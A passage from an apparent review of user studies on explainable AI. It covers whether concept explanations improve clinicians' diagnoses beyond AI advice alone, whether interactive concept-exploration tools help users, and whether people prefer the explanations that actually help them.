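Steering a model's attention has been less successful. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look…* (2024), 18 machine-learning experts judged an image classifier's predictions. Their decisions were right 72.68% of the time with a fixed explanation and 73.57% of the time when they could choose which parts of the picture the model should use and see its new prediction, a negligible difference. (Furby and colleagues swap these two figures.) The experts tried about two new settings per decision,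 so ignoring the controls doesn't explain why they didn't benefit.

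## Do concept explanations improve doctors' diagnoses?

Doctors diagnose more accurately with an AI's advice, but adding a concept explanation to that advice has so far helped them little or not at all. In an experiment with 116 clinicians, the advice raised accuracy in diagnosing melanoma by 6.1 percentage points. The explanation added 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. A follow-up found a gain of 2.8 points from explanations, but practice may account for some of it.

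### Separating the explanation from the advice

Researchers usually test medical AI in a reader study, in which clinicians judge a set of images whose correct diagnoses the researchers know. To isolate the effect of an explanation, a study needs to measure accuracy when clinicians work alone (A₁), when they see the AI's advice (A₂), and when they see the advice with an explanation (A₃). The total gain is

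A₃ − A₁ = (A₂ − A₁) + (A₃ − A₂).

Only A₃ − A₂ is due to the explanation. Comparing A₃ directly with A₁ wrongly attributes the effect of the advice to the explanation as well.

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, first alone and then with the AI's answer and confidence. In the last task, they also saw boxes around up to 12 regions that had contributed most to the answer. Three of the six were also authors of the paper, which is a drawback because they were testing their own system.

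When the same clinicians take part in every condition, differences in skill between them can't distort the comparison. But if they all see the explanations last, some of the gain may come from practice, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment. Researchers can avoid this by varying the order or by assigning a different group to each condition.

### Naming the features of a melanoma

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built an AI that names the features dermatologists look for in magnified photographs of skin. Signs of melanoma include grey patterns and black dots at the edge of a lesion, while a harmless mole (a nevus) may have only one pattern and one colour. The AI diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features, so it is a concept bottleneck model with a very simple last step. It learned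 the features from 3,611 images labelled by 14 dermatologists.

Nearly all of the 116 clinicians were dermatologists. Each judged 14 different images, half of them melanomas, and one repeated image. They first worked alone and chose the features that supported their diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images while seeing the AI's diagnosis. After another break of at least two weeks, they also saw the features the AI had detected, outlines of the relevant regions, and a note on whether the evidence was strong. Nobody told them the images were the same.

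In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of nevi that clinicians identified correctly. The confidence and trust averages are calculated from figures that Chanda and colleagues give for subsets of the images.

| | Alone | With the AI's diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
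| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | – | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Trust in the AI's diagnosis (1–10) | – | 6.72 | 6.95 |

The diagnosis clearly improved clinicians' performance (p < 0.0001), but the explanation did not clearly improve it further (p = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians did better than before, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. Their average with explanations was still well below the 81% that the AI scored on its own.

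Explanations made clinicians agree with the AI slightly more often (p = 0.009). The increase was larger when the AI was wrong, but it was not significant for those cases alone. Assuming the AI was right on about 81% of the images, clinicians accepted an estimated 80% of its correct diagnoses without explanations and 82% with them. On the same assumption, their sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they told right diagnoses from wrong ones, was about 0.5 both with and without explanations, so there is no sign that explanations improved it.

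Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased clinicians' confidence by 12% and trust by 18%, but the averages in the table rose by only about a quarter of a point, or 3.5%. The larger figures presumably come from averaging the percentage change for each image. This exaggerates increases, because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100% while a fall from 4 to 2 counts as −50%. Clinicians were also seeing most of the images for the third time, which might have made them more confident even without explanations.

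Clinicians trusted the AI about equally when it was certain (6.95) and uncertain (6.96), so the notes on the strength of the evidence did not seem to help them decide when to rely on it.

Chanda and colleagues also tested whether clinicians trusted the AI more when it named the same features they had chosen themselves. They measured the overlap as

2 × shared features / (features the clinician chose + features the AI named).

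If a clinician and the AI each name two features and share one, the overlap is 0.5. The average overlap was low, both between clinicians and the AI (0.27) and between two clinicians (0.28).

When the clinician and the AI gave the same diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was 0.087, which was statistically significant but accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust. The correlation was 0.23 for melanomas and −0.10 for nevi. The AI's most common explanation for a nevus was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that merely resembles a melanoma. One of the dermatologists who labelled the training images had used this term for most of the nevi, and many participants disagreed with it. Clinicians' trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the AI's diagnosis than on its reasons. Their average trust rating was 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they didn't.

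### The eye-tracking follow-up

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each judged 16 images while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with an explanation as well (p = 0.013), an average gain equivalent to less than half an image per person. Performance improved for 34 dermatologists, declined for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

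This is better evidence for explanations than the 2024 result, but everyone again saw the explanations last, on images they had already judged. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, so remembering individual images is a less likely cause. Dermatologists could still have become better at the task or more used to working with the AI. No group judged the images twice without explanations, so the study can't show how much of the 2.8 points came from practice. The study also had no phase in which dermatologists worked alone.

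Accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3% among the 25 dermatologists who used the dedicated eye tracker, but the increase was not statistically significant in such a small group.

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why the follow-up found a significant gain and the earlier study didn't. The new AI was more accurate, it showed only its most confident explanation, and participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for each image. These could all matter, but the true gain may also have been the same in both studies. The reported p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of about −1 to 3 points for the 2024 gain and 0.6 to 5 points for the 2025 gain, so a true gain of one or two points would fit both.

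The new AI also had a different structure, predicting the diagnosis directly and the features separately. This let the researchers train it on images without feature labels. The diagnosis therefore no longer depended on the named features alone, so the AI was not strictly a concept bottleneck model. If the gain is real, naming relevant features can help dermatologists even when the AI doesn't compute its diagnosis from them.

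The eye tracking gives little evidence about why accuracy rose. Dermatologists' eyes paused more often when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, both without explanations (19.6 against 14.2 pauses per image) and with them (22.7 against 16.7), so they evidently examined disputed cases more closely. They also paused more often when an explanation was on the screen, but these counts don't show whether they used it to reach a diagnosis.

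### Ten clinicians and a prototype model

Averages can hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The study's AI, adapted from the prototype model ProtoPNet, placed each image in one of 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. The researchers removed weak prototypes so that, on average, four prototypes could account for 80% of the model's reasoning.

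Each clinician judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with both the estimate and the explanation. The estimate reduced error significantly (p = 0.008), but adding the explanation did not reduce it significantly further (p = 0.6). The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates.

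The table shows how each clinician's error changed when the researchers added explanations, and what the clinician wrote about them afterwards. A negative number is an improvement.

| Change in average error (days) | Comment on the explanations, in brief |
|---|---|
| −7.1 | Showed where the model was looking and improved trust |
| −7.1 | Showed where to look, but was sometimes completely wrong |
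| −5.9 | Would feel more confident when scanning in real time |
| −2.8 | Had little influence; some matches came from very different ages |
| −1.1 | Helped with the estimate |
| −0.2 | Very confusing; the marked regions often seemed unrelated to the image |
| +0.4 | Not very useful; evidence that the model is accurate would be enough |
| +1.2 | Made no clear sense, so relied on own skill |
| +4.4 | Lost interest in the model and stopped revealing its predictions |
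| +4.6 | Interesting to see how the AI reached its estimate |

These ten changes average an improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The smaller changes may just be normal variation between sessions, since nobody repeated a stage under the same conditions.

Some of the larger changes probably came from clinicians following the model more often or less often. One of the two clinicians who improved by 7.1 days gave an estimate within the model's range 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them. For the clinician who lost interest, this figure fell from 97% to 69%. Because the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, following it more often would usually reduce their error, even if they learned nothing from the prototypes. The other clinician who improved by 7.1 days is an exception, since their agreement with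 the model rose only from 29% to 37%.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured how far clinicians moved towards the model's estimate. The weight of advice is

(e₁ − e₂) / (e₁ − m),

where e₁ is the clinician's estimate when working alone, e₂ is the later estimate and m is the model's. Someone who moves from 20 weeks to 23 when the model's estimate is 24 has a weight of advice of 0.75. The average was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, not a significant difference. Clinicians became slightly more confident in their estimates, but unlike the dermatologists, they didn't trust the model more. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, which was not significant.

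Sonographers normally estimate fetal age by measuring the head and comparing the result with a growth chart. They are not trained to judge it by eye, and none of the participants had used heatmaps to analyse images before, which may be why several found the prototypes hard to use. The melanoma study, by contrast, used terms that most dermatologists know. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were also more accurate with a familiar form of explanation, which pointed to features of the X-ray, than with prototypes.

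Nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would benefit. But clinicians who later said the explanations had helped tended to have improved (r = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error).

Other studies differ on the role of experience. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more from explanations, and those who rarely used it did worse with explanations than without. The follow-up measured experience in years of practice and found no relation between it and the benefit from explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* also describes a study by Gaube and colleagues, in which less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly. Experience may matter more for resisting bad advice. *When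 Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that in dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, lay people who saw explanations deferred more to the machine (automation bias), while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice.

### When the explanation is wrong

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when explanations contain errors. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was definitely present, maybe present or absent. Twenty X-rays came with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers randomised the order of these conditions, so practice can't explain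 the differences between them.

The AI produced its finding first and then generated a text explanation in the style of the radiology reports it was trained on. Like a concept explanation, the text named things a doctor could look for in the image, but the AI did not compute its finding from them, so it was not a concept bottleneck model.

The AI's suggestions were correct 70% of the time. Three radiologists also rated how factually correct each explanation was, on a scale from 1 to 7. A suggestion and its explanation can differ in correctness. For example, an explanation may accurately describe a cloudy area in the lung even though the AI has named the wrong cause.

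Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with written explanations than with saliency maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. Wrong suggestions with largely correct written explanations were the most misleading, and participants were 10.1 points more likely to accept them than without an explanation. Spitzer and colleagues similarly found that correct pictures of the wrong bird species were especially persuasive.

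When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, however, participants were about six points more accurate with written explanations than with either of the other kinds. This was because a poor text was less likely than a poor saliency map to make them reject the AI's correct advice. The texts seem to have made people more inclined to agree with the AI in general, since they agreed with it 67.3% of the time with texts and 63.8% in the other conditions.

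Participants did best when they saw both forms of explanation and the explanation's quality matched that of the advice, meaning a good explanation for a correct suggestion or a poor one for a wrong suggestion. Seeing both then raised accuracy by 4.3 or 6.3 points over no explanation (the paper gives both figures). When the quality did not match, saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Doctors can't know in advance whether the two match, so the benefit of explanations in practice depends on how often they do. For a concept bottleneck model, this suggests that correctly detected concepts may make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

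Kayser and colleagues also found that explanations took time to read. Participants spent an average of 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation, 42.8 seconds with a text explanation and 43.1 seconds with both forms.

### Which gains belong to the explanation?

Results seem more favourable in a systematic review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026). The review found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured the effect on decisions, 23 reported a positive effect, six mixed effects, four no effect and one a negative effect.

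But not all of the 23 positive results show that explanations improved diagnoses. The review accepted comparisons with unexplained AI advice and comparisons with no AI at all, and in the latter, the gain includes the effect of the advice. One of its positive examples is a study of 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours from MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction alone, and 88.5% with the AI and saliency maps. The 0.8-point difference between the last two was not significant.

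The review doesn't report how many of the other positive results depend on the same comparison, so we can't divide the tally into gains from advice and gains from explanations. Studies that measured all three steps can separate these gains. The last row of the table comes from Bogani and colleagues' experiment with fraudulent emails, in which lay people working alone were 76% accurate. Each condition had different participants, so practice didn't affect the comparison.

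| Task and participants | Explanation | Gain from the advice | Further gain with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, 35 neurosurgeons | Saliency maps | 5.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Melanoma, 116 clinicians | Named features | 6.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Fetal age, 10 clinicians | Prototypes | 7.8 days | 1.4 days |
| Fraudulent emails, 363 lay people | Named concepts | 5 points | 2 points |

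In every row, advice produced a significant gain, but adding explanations produced no significant further gain. The further gain was positive in all four rows, which would be consistent with a small real benefit. However, three of the studies tested the same people in each condition and showed explanations last, so practice would produce the same pattern.

The more rigorous studies in the review are also less encouraging than the 51 studies as a whole. Ud Din and colleagues rate only eight as having a low risk of bias, and describe diagnostic results for three of those. One is the neurosurgeon study. In the second, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed. In the third, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they received an AI's predictions with saliency maps.

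Of the 51 studies, 37 used saliency maps or similar methods. Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations based on concepts or examples more promising. They cite two prostate MRI studies: in one, ten radiologists found lesions no more accurately with saliency-type explanations, while in the other, seven radiologists scored scans more accurately with concept explanations. The studies also differed in design, and their groups were too small to show which type of explanation helps more.

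Only six studies in the review tested concept explanations, and some of them measured opinions instead of diagnoses. In the largest, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of fetal ultrasound images useful in about three quarters of cases. Explanations that combined concept scores with prototypes made six clinicians in another study more confident in the model's predictions, whether those were right or wrong. The review doesn't include either melanoma study or the fetal-age study. Furby and colleagues' dermatology experiment had no control group, so it can't show whether explanations improve diagnoses.

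Changing the format of an explanation may affect how doctors work without making them more accurate. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 clinicians diagnosed simulated cases of lung disease with a conversational AI. The format of its explanations affected how long they took, how much mental effort they reported and how much they trusted the system. They reported the least effort with decision trees and the most with flowcharts, but their diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly.

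## Do interactive tools for exploring a network's concepts help their users?

Users like interactive tools for exploring a network's concepts, and a few people have used them to notice real problems in a dataset. There is little evidence so far that the tools help people draw more accurate conclusions about a model or make better decisions. In a controlled comparison, twelve pathologists strongly preferred an image search with concept sliders to a plain one, but their diagnoses were not measurably more accurate.

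An exploration tool lets users decide what to look at next, much as Achtibat and colleagues did when they followed a watermark from one class to others.

### From stripes to mislabelled tigers

*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its interactive tool with an invented user, Michael, who knows little about AI and wants to understand GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The tool finds concepts with ACE, scores their influence on each class with TCAV, and groups similar concepts from different classes into clusters.

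Michael starts by browsing the clusters. One contains striped patches from both zebras and lionfish, so the network seems to represent the two animals partly by the same feature. He opens the zebra class and sees that its three most influential concepts are all stripes, while grassland and desert rank lower. This is roughly how he would recognise a zebra himself.

He then looks at "tiger cat", a class of striped domestic cats on which the network does badly. A table of errors shows 11 pictures labelled "tiger cat" that the network classified as "tiger". When he opens them, all 11 appear to be mislabelled pictures of tigers.

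Michael also sees that a tiger-stripe concept counts against "tiger cat" more than any other concept does. Huang and colleagues suggest that the tigers in the mislabelled pictures are often too small for the network to detect their stripes. Stripes might instead count against "tiger cat" because they count in favour of "tiger". To find out, Michael would have to correct the labels and retrain the network, or edit the stripes out of some pictures. *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers statistical methods for checking this kind of link between a concept and a class.

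Other tools let users reorganise the concepts. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), users group a network's activations into visual concepts, name them, and set aside any they cannot make sense of. Merging or renaming concepts changes only the user's description of the network.

Removing a concept can mean leaving it out of the analysis or changing the model. *Summit* (2019) found five channels that responded to irrelevant features such as the frame of the picture, and left them out of the analysis, although the network kept using them. In *InterVLS* (2023), users vote on concepts and the model changes in response. Researchers can then measure whether the user's choices improved the model, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did when people pruned concepts.

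### What the evaluations measured

Summit draws a graph of the channels and connections that matter most for a class. Two newer tools work with the thousands of concepts, or "features", that a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model. *ConceptViz* (2025) lets users search for a concept in words, inspect matching features, and test them. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present SAEfarer, which ranks a text classifier's features by how closely they are associated with its predictions and errors. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) present the image search tool SMILY in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*.

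| Tool | Who used it | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | Its designers | Explore an image classifier | Worked examples | Hands in most photographs of one fish |
| ConceptExplainer | 10 people new to concept explanations | Three guided tasks, then free exploration | Ratings, comments | Mostly positive; a couple noticed wrong labels |
| ConceptViz | 12 computer science students | Find the feature closest to "negative emotions", then explore | Ratings, interviews | Averages of 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 |
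| SAEfarer | 5 PhD students | Explore a news classifier for 30 minutes | Usability score, interviews | 79 out of 100 |
| SMILY | 12 pathologists | Diagnose six prostate images | Ratings, accuracy, comparison with a plain search | Strong preference, no significant difference in accuracy |

Designers' own examples show that a tool can lead to a correct discovery. Summit's designers used it to look at the class "tench", a fish, and noticed that the early layers had detectors for fingers, hands and people, but none for fish or water. When they checked the photographs, most showed a person holding the fish. Lionfish, which people seldom hold because of their venomous spines, had no such detectors.

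The designers conclude that the network uses people to recognise a tench. That is plausible, but the detectors may be active partly because hands are in the photographs, even if the network doesn't use them to identify the fish. The lionfish comparison fits both explanations. Covering the hands and checking whether the network still recognises the fish would be a better test. Designers also know their own tool very well and tend to publish their successes, so such examples don't show how often another user would succeed or be misled.

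Interviews are good for finding the problems users run into. Some of SAEfarer's participants found features with high error rates but saw only short snippets of the articles, so they could not tell whether the model or the label was wrong. One thought the quality of the autoencoders would limit the tool. Participants in the ConceptExplainer study sometimes struggled with image patches that had no common theme. One asked why the letters of "police" counted against "police van", which the interface could not explain.

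Usability ratings are weaker evidence. The 12 ConceptViz participants each rated ten statements such as "It is easy to use the system". Of the 120 ratings, 116 were positive and four were neutral. But participants had no other interface to compare it with, and people are often polite about a system when its designers are present. The task about negative emotions could have provided a more objective measure, but the paper doesn't report how many participants found a suitable feature.

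The ConceptExplainer study came closest to recording a correct diagnosis. A couple of participants noticed without prompting that pictures labelled "tiger cat" showed tigers. One of them noticed this by asking why a tiger-cat concept contained tiger stripes, so the concept display seems to have helped. But Huang and colleagues had assigned "tiger cat" as one of the classes, so participants didn't have to find the problem class themselves. A plain gallery of misclassified pictures might have revealed the same thing. In Michael's case, the error table and the pictures were enough.

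### Concept sliders for pathologists

When a pathologist enters an image of a patient's tissue, SMILY retrieves similar images from past cases along with their diagnoses, but it does not make a diagnosis itself. The search may focus on features that don't matter, so pathologists can refine it by cropping the image, picking good examples from the results, or moving sliders for concepts such as "fused glands".

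The sliders use the same kind of concept direction as TCAV. If q is the image's position in the network's internal space, v is the concept's direction and s is the slider setting, the tool looks for past images near

q′ = q + s·v.

Cai and colleagues first tested whether the sliders worked. Pathologists rated how strongly the requested concept appeared in two sets of results, without knowing which set came from the adjusted search. The average rating was 5.4 out of 7 with the adjustment and 2.6 without it.

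In the main study, each of the 12 pathologists diagnosed three images with SMILY and three with a conventional interface that listed the most similar images. The order was random. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, and all the differences are statistically significant.

| | Conventional search | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
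| Help with thinking through the diagnosis | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Trust in the system's capability | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Likelihood of using it in practice | 2.7 | 5.6 |

All 12 participants preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally". These ratings are much more informative than ConceptViz's because participants compared SMILY with a simpler interface. However, they could see which version had the extra features. The comparison also covers all the refinement tools together, so we can't tell how much the concept sliders contributed.

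Neither accuracy (p = 0.55) nor pathologists' confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.7) differed significantly between the interfaces. With only 36 diagnoses per interface, the margin of error on a difference in accuracy would be roughly 20 percentage points either way. The study therefore can't rule out substantial benefit or harm, although its abstract says that pathologists preferred the tools "without a loss in diagnostic accuracy". Cai and colleagues acknowledge that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial. They also chose images that pathologists had previously disagreed about, which made the task realistic but the right answers less certain.

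The sliders could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. The extent of gland fusion helps to distinguish grade 3 from grade 4 prostate cancer. A pathologist who leans towards grade 4 and turns up "fused glands" will tend to see more grade 4 cases because the slider has moved the search towards them, even though the patient's tissue hasn't changed. Yet some participants said that seeing more similar images in their favoured category reassured them. One worried about putting too much of their own interpretation into the search. Cai and colleagues found no sign of worse decisions but warn of confirmation bias.

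Pathologists also used the tools to investigate the search algorithm. When a result surprised them, some cropped out the feature they suspected and searched again, to find out whether the algorithm had made a mistake or they had missed something. This is a sensible experiment that a fixed explanation doesn't allow. Cai and colleagues did not assess whether the pathologists' theories about the algorithm were correct.

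### Why designers prefer open-ended evaluations

Kerrigan and colleagues let participants explore freely so they could follow their own strategies. This is reasonable because people explore a model partly to find problems that nobody has thought to ask about, and a test with one right answer measures only whether they find the problem its designer had in mind. If Huang and colleagues had scored only which concepts tigers and tiger cats share, they would have given no credit for noticing the wrong labels.

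Short sessions may also understate the value of a tool that takes weeks to learn. Summit's designers planned long-term studies in which researchers would use the tool on their own models. The review *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) notes that researchers in this area have worked more on prototypes than on ways to evaluate them.

But free exploration also produces false discoveries, because the more patterns people look at, the more will seem meaningful by chance. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of articles wrong, and 1,000 of its features have nothing to do with the errors and are each active in only five articles. About nine of those features will still have an error rate of 60% or more and will appear near the top of a list sorted by error rate. SAEfarer shows how often each feature is active, which helps a careful user discount such cases. Its rankings also show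 only correlations, as Kerrigan and colleagues point out. ConceptViz lets users go beyond correlation by strengthening or weakening a feature and watching how the model's text changes.

Researchers can score how people explore data without telling them what to look for. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) describes an experiment in which 28 analysts explored samples of data and reported any observations they considered reliable. The samples came from a population whose true patterns were known, so the experimenters could estimate how many of the reported patterns were false.

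### What a fair test would look like

A fair test of a concept tool could use the same approach, letting participants explore freely but requiring them to write down every problem they would want fixed. Half would use the tool, and half a simpler interface with the same pictures, labels and predictions but no concepts. Both groups would need equal training and time. Some models should have planted shortcuts and others should be sound, because otherwise participants could do well by reporting every suspicion they had.

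The researchers would then check each reported problem on new data, because a convincing description can be wrong. If someone reported that a model fails on dogs in snow, they would collect new pictures of dogs in snow and measure the error rate. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested tools that group pictures on which a model does badly. People could often describe what most pictures in a group had in common, but the model did not necessarily do badly on other pictures that fitted the description. Different people also formed different hypotheses from the same group.

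*ReTrace* (2025) shows that a visualisation study can include questions with known answers. Its 18 participants used two displays of a language model's reasoning and a baseline. They judged, among other things, whether the model's answer was correct and how much of its reasoning was verification. For tools that let users change a model, the most direct measure is whether the changed model does better on new data, as in the study by Enouen and Galhotra.

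Such a test would need more people than most of these evaluations had. If 40% of people find a given flaw with the simpler interface and 60% find it with the tool, a study in which each person examines one model needs about 95 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many specialists is hard, and *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes that interfaces to a model's internals have so far mainly served auditors and safety researchers. The study would need fewer people if each person examined several models, using the two interfaces in random order.

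## Do people prefer the explanations that help them?

People don't reliably prefer the explanations that help them most. In one experiment with photographs of food, most people preferred a list of ingredients to example pictures, although they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the pictures. In other studies, the explanation people liked best was also one of the most useful.

### What users of a bird app wanted

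For *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), Princeton researchers interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Some were beginners and others ornithologists. Each saw three real identifications by the app, two of them wrong, with four kinds of explanation: a saliency map, similar training photos, a list of concepts with scores, and prototypes matched to parts of the bird.

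Fourteen of the 20 users named prototypes as their favourite explanation. They liked seeing which part of their own photograph had mattered, and some said the matching resembled how they think about birds. Most also liked the concept lists because birders teach each other the same way, feature by feature. But four found the lists overwhelming or unattractive, and several wanted more specific terms than "long beak" or "white body". Opinions varied most on saliency maps, and many users complained that the maps just highlighted the whole bird. Users found similar photographs easy to understand but uninformative, since they don't show which features the AI used.

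Fourteen users wanted explanations to help them learn to identify birds on their own, while seven wanted them to help decide when to trust the app. Four hoped to learn to take photographs or recordings that the AI could identify more easily. Three, all AI experts, wanted to send corrections to the developers.

One user said they would doubt an identification if the matched parts didn't look alike, but people in HIVE saw this kind of explanation and still accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions. Two of the Merlin users worried that a convincing explanation could make people believe a wrong identification. The researchers designed the explanations themselves, so the interviews show which formats people like, but not whether they would like the explanations a real model produces.

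### Why crowd workers chose examples

In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked 455 crowd workers which of two explanations was better. Each question also showed the input and the model's prediction. The example-based method showed the training items that most resembled the input in the network's internal representation. The other five methods highlighted or listed parts of the input.

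When examples were one of the options, participants chose them in 89.6% of comparisons for images, 84.8% for heartbeat recordings and 70.9% for spoken words. They chose the runner-up in all three, a relative of Grad-CAM, in between 42% and 51% of its comparisons. But for short texts, they chose LIME 70.4% of the time and examples only 43.7%. The study did not test concept explanations or measure whether any explanation helped.

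Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that people disliked some highlights because they marked things a person would ignore. If a model recognises an aeroplane by the sky around it, a good saliency map will highlight the sky, while people may expect it to highlight the plane. Someone checking whether the model relies on a shortcut needs to see this. A low rating can therefore mean that people dislike what the model relies on, even if the explanation shows it accurately.

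The Merlin users' lukewarm response to examples also shows that preferences depend on what people want to do. The crowd workers only had to say which explanation was better, whereas the birders wanted to learn which features to look for.

### A puzzle with a hidden rule

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, measured both preference and performance, but in separate studies. Their system explains why a player's plan fails in a computer game. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a player may ask why the character can't walk left. The system answers that the character can move left only if there is no skull on the left, and there is one.

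To find the missing condition, the system first lists every concept absent from the situation where the action failed. It then samples similar situations in which the action works. After each such situation s, it updates the list of candidates H:

H ← H ∩ C(s),

where C(s) is the set of concepts present in s. A necessary condition must be present whenever the action works, so the system can discard any concept that is missing. The full version uses probabilities because the classifiers that detect the concepts can make mistakes.

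Nineteen of 20 graduate students preferred the concept explanation to a shorter message that only identified which action had failed and where. In a similar comparison about why a plan was too costly, 16 of another 20 preferred the concept explanation. Both groups rated the explanations they chose as only moderately complete, averaging 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5.

Other students then played a version of Sokoban, a game in which players push a box to a target. They had to turn on a switch before they could push the box. When they broke this rule, they saw either a concept explanation or a saliency map, and had to start again.

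| | Concept explanation | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 25 |
| Average time | 43.8 s | 134.2 s |
| Average number of steps | 35.9 | 52.6 |

Both differences were statistically significant. But the concept explanation named the missing condition, while the map only highlighted an area that included the switch, so the concept group had much less to work out. The researchers also left out 12 players who did not report looking at the explanation.

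The two studies don't show that people preferred the more helpful explanation, because the first compared concepts with a short message and the second compared them with saliency maps. Players might have found the switch just as quickly with the short message or no explanation, but nobody played the game that way.

### Ingredients or examples

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared preference and performance directly. Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgement of whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgement with either a list of the main ingredients it had recognised (a simple concept explanation) or four pictures of meals it had identified as similar.

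In one experiment, 183 people saw an explanation and predicted the AI's answer, which is a version of forward simulation. Buçinca and colleagues call this a "proxy task" because it stands in for a real decision. In the other experiment, 65 people saw the AI's answer with explanations and judged the fat content themselves. Everyone in these groups used both kinds of explanation.

| | Example pictures | Ingredient list |
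|---|---|---|
| Preferred when predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Accuracy at predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred when judging the meal | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy at judging the meal when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy at judging the meal when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference therefore reversed when they had to judge the meals. Most preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients, but they overruled its mistakes less often than those of the AI that showed pictures. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.1 with pictures and 0.8 with ingredients, and they were also more inclined to accept the AI's answer with ingredients. The researchers repeated both experiments and found the same main results.

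However, the figures in the table imply that people were only slightly less accurate overall with ingredients, the format they preferred (about 73%, against 74% with pictures), because the AI was usually right. As in Nguyen and colleagues' bird experiment, the better format depends on how often the AI is wrong. Taken at face value, these figures would favour ingredients if the AI were wrong in fewer than about one case in six.

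### Why people like explanations that don't help

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. People who predicted the AI's answer had to study the explanation, and they said the ingredients took more thought. People who judged the meals could just accept the AI's answer. They may have skipped checking the ingredients but still taken the detailed list as a sign that the AI was competent.

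In a follow-up, 11 people thought aloud as they judged the meals. Eight preferred the pictures, as most people had in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them examine the explanations. This fits the effort account, but the group was small and mostly graduate students. Many also said pictures made errors easier to spot, yet they accepted wrong advice more often with pictures, so people can be wrong even about which explanation reveals errors.

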